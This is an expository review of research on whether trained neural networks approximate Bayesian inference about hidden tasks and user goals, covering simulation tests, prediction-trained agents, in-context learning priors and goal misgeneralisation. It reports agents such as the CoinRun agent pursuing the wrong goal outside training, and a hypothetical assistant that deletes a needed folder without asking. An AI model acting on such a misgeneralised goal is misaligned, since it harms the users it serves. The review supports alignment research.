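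Defenders of the Bayesian view accept that these conditions hold only approximately. *Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026), a review that treats much of modern machine learning as Bayesian prediction, separates exact identities from limit theorems and from approximations that researchers have to measure. It classes the result about the best forecaster as exact, but describes it as "a statement about the objective, not about the artifact", and it classes a trained network as an approximation.

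One way to measure the approximation is to check the martingale property, which holds when a forecaster's expected next forecast equals its current one, as it does for a Bayesian forecaster. After three heads in four tosses, the coin forecast is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, and weighting these by their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 gives an average of 2/3. Both reviews acknowledge that language models violate this property. Genewein and colleagues see the violation as a gap between the ideal and finite networks rather than as a refutation. Their view is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the optimum and so does not by itself establish how Bayesian any particular network is.

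### Behaviour, internal state and computation

Even if all the conditions hold and the network behaves exactly as a Bayesian agent would on the training distribution, the theorem does not imply that the network's internal state carries the reward posterior, or that it arrived at this posterior by applying Bayes' rule. The training score depends only on outputs. For the coin, a program could reach the minimum loss by looking up a stored forecast for each history, by counting heads and applying the formula, or by keeping a probability for each possible bias and multiplying it by a likelihood after every toss.

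Ortega and colleagues claim that the network's memory tracks sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the history that keep everything relevant to the best output. Two histories that call for different outputs, now or later, must leave the memory in different states. If a coin is tossed 20 times, there are 1,048,575 possible histories that could precede a toss, but only 210 possible combinations of the number of heads and the number of tosses so far. There is therefore some reason to expect a network with limited capacity to learn these counts, which determine the posterior.

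But the summary need not be that compact. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, point out that a network may reach different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although the Bayesian forecast is the same. They treat it as a separate, stronger claim that networks perform Bayesian updates "under the hood", and their experiments on small networks largely but not completely supported it. A full transcript of the history would also be a sufficient statistic, since the posterior can be computed from it given the prior and the likelihood. Finding such information in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses a posterior. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) draws this distinction and reports that networks trained on perceptual tasks mostly re-encoded their inputs instead of representing a posterior explicitly.

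How much information a network must keep in its internal state also depends on what the training objective scores. The table compares an assistant that must immediately choose what to do with the folder and a network that predicts whether the user will discard the next file.

| Files seen | P(A) | Best action | Best forecast of a discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | Ask | 0.780 |
| One discarded | 0.923 | Ask | 0.854 |
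| One kept | 0.364 | Ask | 0.518 |
| Two discarded | 0.973 | Act | 0.884 |
| Two kept | 0.075 | Do nothing | 0.345 |

The assistant can treat the three "ask" rows as identical without losing reward, even though P(A) ranges from 0.364 to 0.923. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a representation that supports an optimal decision may merge any inputs that share an optimal action. If the assistant can keep watching, it must remember more, because another discarded file would make it act in one of these cases and ask in the other two. It still needs to remember only enough to choose correctly later.

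The forecasting network has to distinguish all five rows. Its forecast f is 0.3 + 0.6 × P(A), so anyone who knows the user model can recover P(A) as (f − 0.3)/0.6. This works only because A and B predict different behaviour. If two hypotheses predicted the same sorting but different wishes about the folder, perfect forecasts would reveal only their combined probability. Forecasting still constrains the internal state more than reward does. Consistent with this, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that adding a prediction objective brought agents' internal states closer to Bayesian belief states.

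*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) makes the boldest claim about the computation itself. It derives how log-loss training changes the parts of a single attention block, the component that lets a transformer look back at earlier items, and concludes that training reliably builds the machinery for Bayesian inference if the architecture supports the necessary operations, such as accumulating evidence and retrieving a hypothesis by its content. This would be a reason to expect a network to perform Bayesian inference internally, rather than only produce outputs that match it. But the derivation covers one block trained to predict, not a large network trained on reward, where a lookup rule may score just as well as Bayesian inference. The supporting experiments also used controlled tasks with known posteriors.

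A correct posterior doesn't determine how the network uses it, as with the assistant that tracks P(A) but always compares it with 0.95. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that update the same probability in the same way and report the same value when asked. Both must label inputs, and a hidden bit determines whether the labels are reversed. One system uses its inferred value of the bit and labels every input correctly, while the other ignores that value and is wrong whenever the labels are reversed.

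## What has been found inside small trained agents?

The theorem about the best forecaster does not determine a network's internal state, so researchers have examined the states of small networks directly. They use games simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution for comparison. Networks trained on these games usually play almost as well as the Bayesian agent. Researchers can often recover the Bayesian agent's belief from a trained network's memory, but the memory tends to hold much other information too, and they can recover nearly as much of the belief from many untrained networks.

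### State-machine simulation

Mikulik and colleagues compare a network with a Bayesian agent by treating both as state machines. A state machine has an internal state, a rule that updates this state with each input, and a rule that produces an output. A recurrent network with fixed weights fits this description, and its state is the numbers in its memory. The Bayesian coin forecaster also fits, and its state is the number of heads and the number of tosses so far.

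Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ (phi) translates every state of N into a state of M and meets two conditions:

- Transitions: updating N on an input and then translating gives the same state as translating first and then updating M on that input.
- Outputs: M produces the same output from the translated state as N does from the original.

If each machine simulates the other, they count as computationally equivalent.

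Nobody can check every state of a network with a continuous memory, so Mikulik and colleagues test the conditions approximately. They feed both machines the same sampled histories, train a small network as φ, and measure two errors on fresh histories. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the translated states and the states the other machine reaches. If this error is zero at every step of every history, the translation also preserves the transitions. To measure the output dissimilarity, they put the translated state into the other machine and compare its output with the original machine's output.

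Suppose a network forecasts coin tosses by storing a full transcript, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and applying the formula (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). φ can translate the network's state into a belief state by counting, but it can't recover the network's state from the belief state. The belief state "two heads in three tosses" corresponds to the transcripts 110, 101 and 011, and φ can return only one state for it. The answer with the smallest error is their average, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has a mean squared error of 2/9 against each transcript. This average still gives the correct forecast of 3/5, because its entries add up to 2.

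A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as a belief, from a network's activations. It tests only whether the network's states can be translated into beliefs. The transcript network would pass this test perfectly, and so would a network that stored the same transcript but did not use it when choosing its output. Simulation is stricter because it also compares outputs and requires a translation from beliefs to network states, which fails if the network distinguishes histories that lead to the same belief. Testing outputs after translating from belief to network is also a form of causal intervention, because it overwrites the network's memory with a state built from the belief alone.

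Even equivalence in both directions would not show that a network applies Bayes' rule, because a lookup table indexed by the two counts would pass every test.

### Optimal behaviour and oversized memories

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues applied the method to 14 tasks with exact solutions. In ten, a recurrent network had to forecast the next draw from a distribution with hidden parameters, such as a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers with unknown average payoffs and must balance trying both against using the one that looks better. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks per task, using log-loss for the forecasts and reward for the bandits.

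The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian agent in their forecasts and in the reward they earned. Networks trained from different random starting weights behaved nearly the same way. Networks given only a short window of recent steps did much worse, as expected if good play requires a summary of the whole history.

Before comparing internal states, the researchers reduced each network's memory of 64 or 512 numbers to the two to four directions in which it varied most, to match the size of the Bayesian state. These directions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variance after training and 93 to 98 per cent before it, so the high percentages are not evidence that training produced a compact summary.

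State dissimilarity was low in almost all tasks, though somewhat higher for the bandits. Output dissimilarity was low when Mikulik and colleagues translated from network to belief, but not always when they translated from belief to network. So the Bayesian agent simulated the networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues think this is probably because the networks had not fully learned to ignore the order of past observations, which training did not require them to do. The method may also have contributed, because when they built a network state from a belief, they set only the leading two to four directions and fixed the others at their average values, losing any useful information in those others.

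Untrained networks with random weights often had state dissimilarities no worse than those of trained networks. Of the results, this one most complicates reading beliefs from activations. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network maps almost every history to a different memory state. The memory would then store the history in scrambled form, and a flexible enough φ could compute the belief from it. Finding a user's probable goals in an assistant's memory with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the assistant learned to infer them, unless the same probe does clearly worse on an untrained copy.

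### Agents trained to predict

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo and colleagues, October 2025) extends the comparison to harder games and two kinds of agent. The ordinary agent is a recurrent network trained only on reward. Its memory feeds a small bottleneck layer, and further layers use the bottleneck's output to choose an action. The predictive agent has the same layers, but its memory and bottleneck are trained only to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty on large changes in the bottleneck's estimate from one step to the next. Reward trains only the layers that choose the action.

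The games require more than a standard bandit does. In the Tiger game, one door hides a tiger (−100) and the other a treasure (+10). The agent can listen for the tiger (−1), and what it hears is correct 80 per cent of the time in the easier version and 70 per cent in the harder one. If it believes with probability p that a door is safe, opening that door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.909. Starting from even odds, two matching sounds raise p to 0.941 at 80 per cent accuracy. At 70 per cent they raise it only to 0.845, and the agent needs a third matching sound to reach 0.927. In the dynamic version, the tiger also changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step, so older sounds are less reliable evidence of where it is.

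The oracle bandit has eleven arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner. An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the winning arm gets a total reward of 25.55 on average, ignoring discounting, compared with 14.4 for one that tries the ordinary arms in turn until it finds the winner. In the hidden-goal task, an agent moves a cart along a track and must infer from noisy rewards which of two points is the goal.

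The table gives the state dissimilarity for the translation from belief to network, the direction in which the transcript network fails. Lower values mean that the network's state is closer to depending on the belief alone.

| Task | Ordinary agent near-optimal? | Bottleneck: ordinary agent | Bottleneck: predictive agent | Memory: ordinary agent | Memory: predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
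| Two-armed bandit | Yes | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | Yes | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.295 | 0.144 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | No | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Oracle bandit | No | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| Hidden-goal cart | Yes | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.328 |

The predictive agent came close to optimal reward in all five tasks. Its bottleneck was closer to the Bayesian belief state than the ordinary agent's in every task, including those where the two played equally well. The recurrent memory stayed far from the belief state in both agents, and in the two-armed bandit the predictive agent's memory was farther from it than the ordinary agent's. Training on predictions produced a belief-like layer in an otherwise redundant network. The exact ratios call for some caution because the error is measured in units of each network's own activations,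 so it is smaller for a network whose activations vary less.

In the dynamic Tiger game with 80 per cent accuracy, the error in reading the belief from the bottleneck was 0.0004 for the ordinary agent and 0.0010 for the predictive one. A probe would therefore rank the ordinary agent first, but both errors are so small that a researcher relying on probes would conclude that the two agents represent the belief equally well. Only the translation from belief to network reverses the ranking and shows how much more the ordinary agent's state depends on other features of the history.

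The ordinary agent failed differently in the oracle bandit, because its bottleneck lost information. It learned to consult the oracle but did not use the answer consistently, like an assistant that asks about the folder and then deletes it regardless. Reading the belief from the bottleneck gave a mean squared error of 0.065, with large differences between training runs, while guessing equal probabilities for all ten arms after the oracle has answered gives 0.09. Reading the belief from the recurrent memory gave an error of only 0.005, so the memory mostly held the answer, but the answer often did not reach the layers that choose the action.

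Kuo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to prediction, and their additional experiments mostly support this. When they removed the penalty in the two-armed bandit, the bottleneck's error rose only from 0.008 to 0.010, still far below the ordinary agent's 0.054. Training the memory on reward as well did not bring the bottleneck closer to the belief state overall. In the oracle bandit, however, removing the penalty sharply increased the output errors.

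They also tested whether the better representation helps in new tasks. Agents trained on a version of the dynamic Tiger game with 70 per cent accuracy played a version with 80 per cent accuracy, without further training. The predictive agent scored −15.9 and the ordinary agent −25.6. Kuo and colleagues describe the better score as near-optimal, but it may reflect caution more than correct updating. With their discount factor, an agent that always listened and never opened a door would score −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40, the shortest and longest episodes in this task.

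In the other transfer test, agents trained on oracle bandits in which the winner was always one of arms 1 to 5, and then continued training with winners among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new arms significantly faster. Since its weights were still changing, this result is about how easily training can extend a representation. It doesn't show that the agent could have inferred a winner among arms 6 to 10 without the further training. An exact Bayesian agent whose prior covered only arms 1 to 5 couldn't have done so either.

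### Why redundant states matter

A network that keeps separate states for equivalent histories can still behave perfectly, but the failure of one-to-one mapping limits how much one can conclude from a test. In the disk-tidying example, the odds that the user wants the folder gone fall from 4 to 12/7, a probability of 0.63, after one discarded file and one kept file, in either order. An agent that acts on the belief alone must do the same thing in both cases, so a tester who sees it ask after "discarded, kept" knows it will also ask after "kept, discarded".

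If a network represents two orders of the same evidence as separate states, correct action after one order does not show that it will act correctly after the other. Training may have corrected its action for the common order and left an error in the rare one. The problem grows with the length of the history, because the number of possible sequences rises much faster than the number of belief states. Separate states also make it less reliable to read beliefs from activations. A probe fitted to common histories may misread a rare one if the network represents the same belief differently there.

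The opposite failure, in which one network state represents several different beliefs, can be more harmful because the agent lacks information that the Bayesian agent would use. The ordinary agent's bottleneck lacked such information in the oracle bandit. Even merging that is harmless in training becomes harmful if the stakes change so that the beliefs require different actions.

### Assisting someone who is still learning

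None of these tasks involves a human. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Chan and colleagues, comes closer to reward inference, because a simulated human sees the rewards and the robot does not. In each of 50 rounds, the human suggests one of four arms, and the robot may pull that arm or a different one. The robot has to work out which arm is best from her suggestions, while she is still learning this herself.

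An exact solution would track a joint belief about the payoffs θ and the human's internal state, including what she has learned so far. Chan and colleagues considered standard planners too slow for their large experiments, so they instead trained a recurrent network on reward, with no explicit belief in the program.

One type of simulated human repeats the last arm if its reward was 1 and switches to another at random if it was 0. She plays poorly alone, but her suggestions reveal every reward. If she suggests the arm the robot just pulled, for example, the robot can infer that the reward was 1. A robot that decodes her suggestions can play as well as someone who sees the rewards. The trained pair's regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm, was 3.5, close to the best unassisted player's 3.2. This suggests that the network extracted most of the information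 in the human's choices.

In another version, the robot must decide in each round whether to pull an arm or let the human choose, and it learns about her preferences only by letting her choose. The trained robot first pulled arms at random so that she could learn their payoffs, then let her choose while it watched, and finally pulled the arm it had identified as best. It skipped the first phase if its training partner already knew the payoffs. This behavior is consistent with deferring because the information is worth having, but also with following a fixed timetable. The experiments did not test whether the robot watched for longer when her choices left more doubt.

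The experiments also measured the harm from a wrong model of the human. Chan and colleagues calculated an approximate posterior over θ from five choices by a human who usually picks the arm with the best record so far. With the correct likelihood, the log-density of the true θ was 0.49. With a likelihood that assumed she already knew the best arm, it was −0.23, so the evidence made the estimate worse than the uniform prior, whose log-density is 0. The trained networks showed the same pattern with this human. A robot trained on the correct model raised the reward by 2.13, and one trained on a human who knows the best arm lowered it by 3.95. The robot trained on the correct model also helped three other kinds of imperfect learner, with gains between 0.33 and 1.76. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the setting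 to risk-averse humans, but let the robot see the rewards.

In a 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, first author Lawrence Chan concedes that the paper doesn't make it obvious that the networks' policies are optimal. He had verified some of them with classic POMDP solvers, which track an explicit belief, and wishes he had included more of those results. He also thinks that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that training a black-box network avoids the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm. He thinks a simple application with data from real people would have made the paper stronger.

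### From levers to people

A bandit is formally close to an assistance game with a fixed human policy, in which the human's actions are evidence, like the sounds in the Tiger game. The bandit results therefore make it plausible that reward training can produce a near-optimal assistant in a small game, and that the assistant's memory will contain the evidence about θ, though not necessarily condensed into a posterior.

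Real reward inference involves difficulties that these tasks leave out. The sounds in the Tiger game have a fixed reliability, whereas the meaning of a person's choice depends on what she knows, what mistakes she makes and whether she is trying to teach. The Bayesian states in these games also contain at most ten numbers. The meta-reviewer who recommended the paper by Mikulik and colleagues for NeurIPS had a similar doubt, writing that analytically solvable tasks "seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance". Another reviewer noted that most of the paper's tasks involve forecasting, so it mainly compares two kinds of filter rather than two kinds of agent.

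Mikulik, Kuo and their colleagues looked inside networks that had no human to learn from, while Chan and colleagues trained networks to learn from a simulated human but did not compare the networks' memories with a posterior. That comparison could be made in the assistive bandit, at least when the human repeats winning arms and abandons losing ones. The robot can then reconstruct every reward except the latest, and the exact belief state reduces to a count of successes and failures for each of the four arms.

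## What happens when the user's reward lies outside the training distribution?

Most tests of the small agents drew the hidden quantity from the same distribution as in training. A deployed assistant will eventually serve someone whose wishes the simulator never generated. Its network may then still perform correct Bayesian inference, but from a prior that excludes the user's true reward, or it may stop approximating Bayesian inference. Either failure can produce a confident mistake, but the two need different remedies.

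### The task distribution as a prior

A meta-trained network gets its prior from how often each kind of user appears in training. If one simulated user in five needs the folder, the best-scoring network behaves as though it gave that hypothesis a prior probability of 0.2. If a kind of user never appears in training, its frequency is zero, and the loss never trains the network to allow for such a user. An exact Bayesian agent with the same prior does no better, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

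Genewein and colleagues describe what this means for prompting, which tries to steer a network through its input. Some prompt can concentrate the posterior on any task with non-zero prior probability, but none can do so for a task outside the prior's support. Prompting may also fail to produce a mixture of supported tasks, because evidence usually drives the posterior towards one of them. An assistant trained on individual users might have this problem when two people share a computer.

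A coin example shows how confident these errors can be. Suppose every training coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, both equally common, and the forecaster then meets a fair coin. A head is four times as likely from the 0.8 coin as from the 0.2 coin, and a tail is a quarter as likely. The odds in favor of the 0.8 coin therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails have appeared, and each extra head multiplies them by four. After two more heads than tails, the odds are 16 to 1, so the forecaster gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.94. Its forecast of heads on the next toss is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76, although the true probability is 0.5.

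The table compares this forecast with that of the earlier coin forecaster, which has a uniform prior and forecasts (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2).

| Heads | Tails | Forecast, two-coin prior | Forecast, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 51 | 49 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 52 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Under the two-coin prior, 51 heads in 100 tosses are the same evidence as 3 heads in 4, because heads outnumber tails by two in both cases. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the counts of heads and tails differ by at least two about 92 per cent of the time, and the forecaster then assigns at least 94 per cent probability to one of the biased coins. This happens more often in longer sequences. While the forecaster is nearly certain, it loses about 1.32 bits per toss on average, compared with 1 bit for someone who always forecasts 0.5.

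A small prior probability of a fair coin would have prevented this. If one training coin in a hundred had been fair, an exact Bayesian forecaster that saw 20 heads and 20 tails would assign a probability of 0.99 to the coin being fair.

The same thing can happen in the disk-tidying example, with worse consequences. Suppose a third kind of user, C, discards related files with probability 0.9, as a user who wants the folder gone does, but still needs the folder. An assistant trained only on A and B sees two discarded files, computes P(A) = 0.973, and deletes the folder without asking. The assistant's uncertainty was supposed to protect the user, but the evidence has removed it. Now suppose C has a prior probability of 0.05 and the other two shrink in proportion, to 0.76 for A and 0.19 for B. After two discarded files, P(A) is 0.914, below the 0.95 at which deleting is better than asking. However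 many more files the user discards, P(A) stays below 0.76/0.81, or about 0.938, so this assistant always asks before deleting.

### A wrong prior or a failure of inference

In these examples, every calculation is correct. The other kind of failure occurs when a network that matched the Bayesian agent in training stops matching it on unfamiliar inputs. The test on long sequences described earlier used the same hypotheses as training and changed only the length, so the prior did not cause the failure. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed because their position encodings, the numbers that mark each item's place in the sequence, took values that never occurred in training. They conclude that outside the training distribution a network's behaviour depends on its architecture's inductive biases, which Bayesian theory does not cover.

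A single unfamiliar user can cause both failures in turn. With the two training coins, about 22 per cent of sequences begin with three heads and one tail in some order. Training has corrected the network's forecasts many times on such histories, so we expect it to forecast about 0.76 when the fair coin produces one. That forecast is correct inference from the wrong prior. But the chance that a training coin gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses is less than 2 in 100 billion. Training has almost certainly never corrected the network on such a history, so its forecast there could be anything.

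A researcher can tell the failures apart by giving an exact Bayesian agent the training prior, running it on the same unfamiliar histories, and comparing its outputs with the network's. If they agree, the prior is wrong and the inference is sound. With the coins, the network's forecast should be 0.76 whenever heads outnumber tails by two, regardless of the order or number of tosses. It should also stay between 0.2 and 0.8, because it is an average of those two numbers. A forecast of 0.9 after a long run of heads would therefore rule out inference from the two-coin prior. A forecast of 0.51 after 51 heads in 100 tosses would also rule it out, but would suggest inference from a broader prior, so the comparison should include the uniform forecaster too. Actions are less informative than forecasts. For example, either failure could explain why the agent that Shah and colleagues observed followed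 a misleading bot.

### When a finite set of tasks gives a broad prior

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that networks learn a prior confined to their training tasks only when those tasks are few. If the theorem about the best forecaster described real networks exactly, they would always learn such a prior, because training always uses a finite set of tasks. "In-context learning" means adapting to examples in the input without changing the weights.

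In their experiments, a task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. Each example consists of eight random numbers x and a target y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus noise with variance σ². A transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each target in turn. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence used one of these. They then tested the transformer on the M training tasks and on new tasks from the same Gaussian.

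Both priors have exact solutions. For a uniform prior over the M training tasks, the best estimate of w is an average of the stored lists,

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where the sum in the exponent runs over the examples seen so far. A stored task that fits them badly gets almost no weight. For the Gaussian prior over all possible tasks, the best estimate is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. It needs no list of tasks.

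With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first estimator, which stores the training tasks. It was nearly optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training it on more sequences from the same tasks made it more like the first estimator when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but more like ridge regression above that threshold, even though the first estimator would have had a lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, the transformer had seen nearly 4,000 sequences from each task and still did as well as ridge regression on tasks midway between two training tasks.

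Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had stored the tasks imprecisely. They compared it with an estimator that replaced each stored task with a distribution of similar ones, using whatever width worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this estimator.

"Non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian relative to the prior over the training tasks. The transformer's predictions were close to those of a Bayesian with the Gaussian prior. This is evidence against the idea that the list of training tasks fixes the prior, and falling short of the optimum the theorem describes helped the network generalise. But ridge regression can be computed directly from the examples without representing a posterior, so matching its predictions doesn't show that the network represents one.

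The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. This is encouraging for covering a large space of preferences, since the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. The threshold was also higher for larger networks, at least among the small ones, and lower with more weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, though the penalty made performance worse. The new tasks were not in the training set, but they came from the same Gaussian, so the experiment did not test tasks outside that distribution, such as ones with weights ten times larger.

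### Outside the range of the training tasks

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested transformers further from their training data. They trained them on mixtures of function classes, such as straight lines and sine waves, or linear functions with all 20 weights non-zero and linear functions with only two. From a few examples, a transformer trained on a mixture could identify the function's class and predict almost as well as one trained on that class alone. A Bayesian agent with a prior over both classes would do the same.

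The transformers then received examples from a weighted sum of a line and a sine wave. When one component dominated, the predictions were reasonable and resembled that component. When both contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic in ways the examples did not justify. The transformers also predicted sine waves with fairly rare frequencies well but failed on extreme ones. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples should have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

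The reasonable predictions look like correct inference from a narrow prior, which picks the nearest hypothesis the prior includes. The erratic ones look more like failed inference, but the experiment can't confirm this. The training data contained no noise, and in general no single line or sine wave passes exactly through points from a sum of the two, so every hypothesis has a likelihood of zero and Bayes' rule defines no posterior to compare the predictions with. Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with noise added, where a posterior would exist, but they don't compare the transformers' predictions with it. They conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on any built-in capacity to generalise.

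Later work suggests that conclusion is too pessimistic for simple tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) again trained transformers on linear functions, but varied a kind of task diversity other than the number of tasks. As diversity increased, the transformers switched from a solution that worked only within the training distribution to one that worked across the whole space of tasks. Similar transitions occurred in nonlinear regression. A network can therefore learn to handle tasks that had zero probability in training, which no exact Bayesian agent with the training prior could do.

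### Why networks generalise first and memorise later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain when networks adopt the narrow prior and when they adopt the broad one. They compare transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over the tasks seen in training, and the generalising predictor has a prior over the distribution that produced those tasks. In one setting, which is close to the coin example, the transformer sees coloured balls drawn from a hidden urn and predicts the next colour. The memorising predictor averages over the training urns, as the two-coin forecaster averages over its two coins. With two colours, the generalising predictor would follow the uniform forecaster's formula.

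The transformers stayed close to one predictor or the other, or moved between them, in this setting, in linear regression and in a classification task. They memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they generalised first, then gradually lost the ability to generalise as training on the same tasks continued.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a second layer of Bayesian reasoning, over the two predictors. In their model of training, a predictor has more influence if it explains the training data well and less if it is complex. The memorising predictor always fits the training tasks at least as well, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. Early in training, its small advantage in fit does not make up for this complexity, but the advantage accumulates with more data and eventually outweighs it. Adding tasks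 makes memorising more complex, so the switch comes later, and the delay grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. With three free parameters, this model predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly, without access to their weights.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces the two strategies to different circuits and replaces the single threshold with two. Its two-layer transformers train on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before, and learn to predict the next state. The generalising circuit looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. The memorising circuit summarises the whole sequence, uses the summary to identify the chain, and retrieves that chain's transition probabilities from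 the network's weights.

Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms before the full generalising circuit. Between the two thresholds, the generalising circuit forms first, but the memorising one eventually displaces it. As K approaches the upper threshold, the time this takes grows roughly as the inverse square of the remaining distance. Gibson and colleagues infer from this trend that a network above the upper threshold would generalise indefinitely, because it can no longer reliably store and retrieve the individual chains. Raventós and colleagues had also seen networks below their threshold approach ridge regression and then move away from it, so the newer accounts refine their result more than they contradict it.

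When an assistant is trained on simulated users, a test of generalisation applies only to the version tested. Further training on the same users could replace a broad prior with a narrow one while the training score keeps improving. A larger network may also be able to store more users, in which case more distinct users would be needed to prevent that change.

### Two rewards that agree throughout training

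Training on more tasks doesn't help if they all leave the same question open. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. One demonstration was the earlier example of the agent rewarded for collecting a coin, in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

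"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" assign the same reward to every training episode, so training wouldn't change the prior odds between them for a Bayesian agent that considered both. The agent would still be unsure when it first saw a coin in the middle of a level, and asking the user could be worthwhile. The trained agent had no way to ask, and nothing in its training would have favoured keeping both goals open. Its network also had no memory, and the goal never varied between levels, so it had nothing to infer within an episode. The experiment therefore shows which goal training selects when two fit the data, but it doesn't test whether an agent that infers goals would fail in the same way.

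The same ambiguity could still affect an assistant that does infer goals. If every unwanted folder in training is also old, a network might compute a perfect posterior over whether the user wants old folders removed. It would score as well as a network that tracked what she wanted, but would do worse once she had an old folder she needed.

It can be hard to guess which of two such goals a network's inductive biases will favour. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. An agent's internal estimates may not reveal its goal either. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest estimates to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made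 the wall permeable, the actor ran past those positions and through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, the same paper compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent was pursuing some reward or that it was following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave paths towards the wrong goal a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave paths from an agent that had memorised its moves a probability of 0.07. The method uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's reward from its behaviour, as an assistant would infer a person's. It needs a prior over possible goals, and the researchers concede that a useful one is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

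### What can be done about it

One remedy is to widen the task distribution. The regression results show that this can work, and the loss of accuracy is modest. By the bound discussed earlier, a Bayesian forecaster that starts with two equally likely types of user loses at most 1 bit learning which one it faces, and one that starts with 1,024 loses at most 10. But acting on a broader prior has a drawback, because the assistant that allows for user C has to ask a question every time it considers deleting a folder, even if it never meets such a user.

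It is less clear how many tasks are enough when each is complicated. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the best methods of the time usually struggled with an unseen robot manipulation task after practising on ten or even 45 others. The regression experiments used thousands of tasks, but a simulated user with realistic habits takes more work to build than a list of eight weights. Making better use of the similarities between tasks might reduce the number needed. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Qian, 2025) reports that agents adapted better to tasks outside the training distribution when their learned task beliefs also encoded how similar tasks are to one another. The tests used simulated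 robots, and the agents did not have to infer a human's wishes.

Deliberate coverage takes less extra training data if the designer knows which features might stop occurring together. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level went on to find coins anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the goal was a piece of cheese placed randomly within a region in one corner. That agent, however, kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

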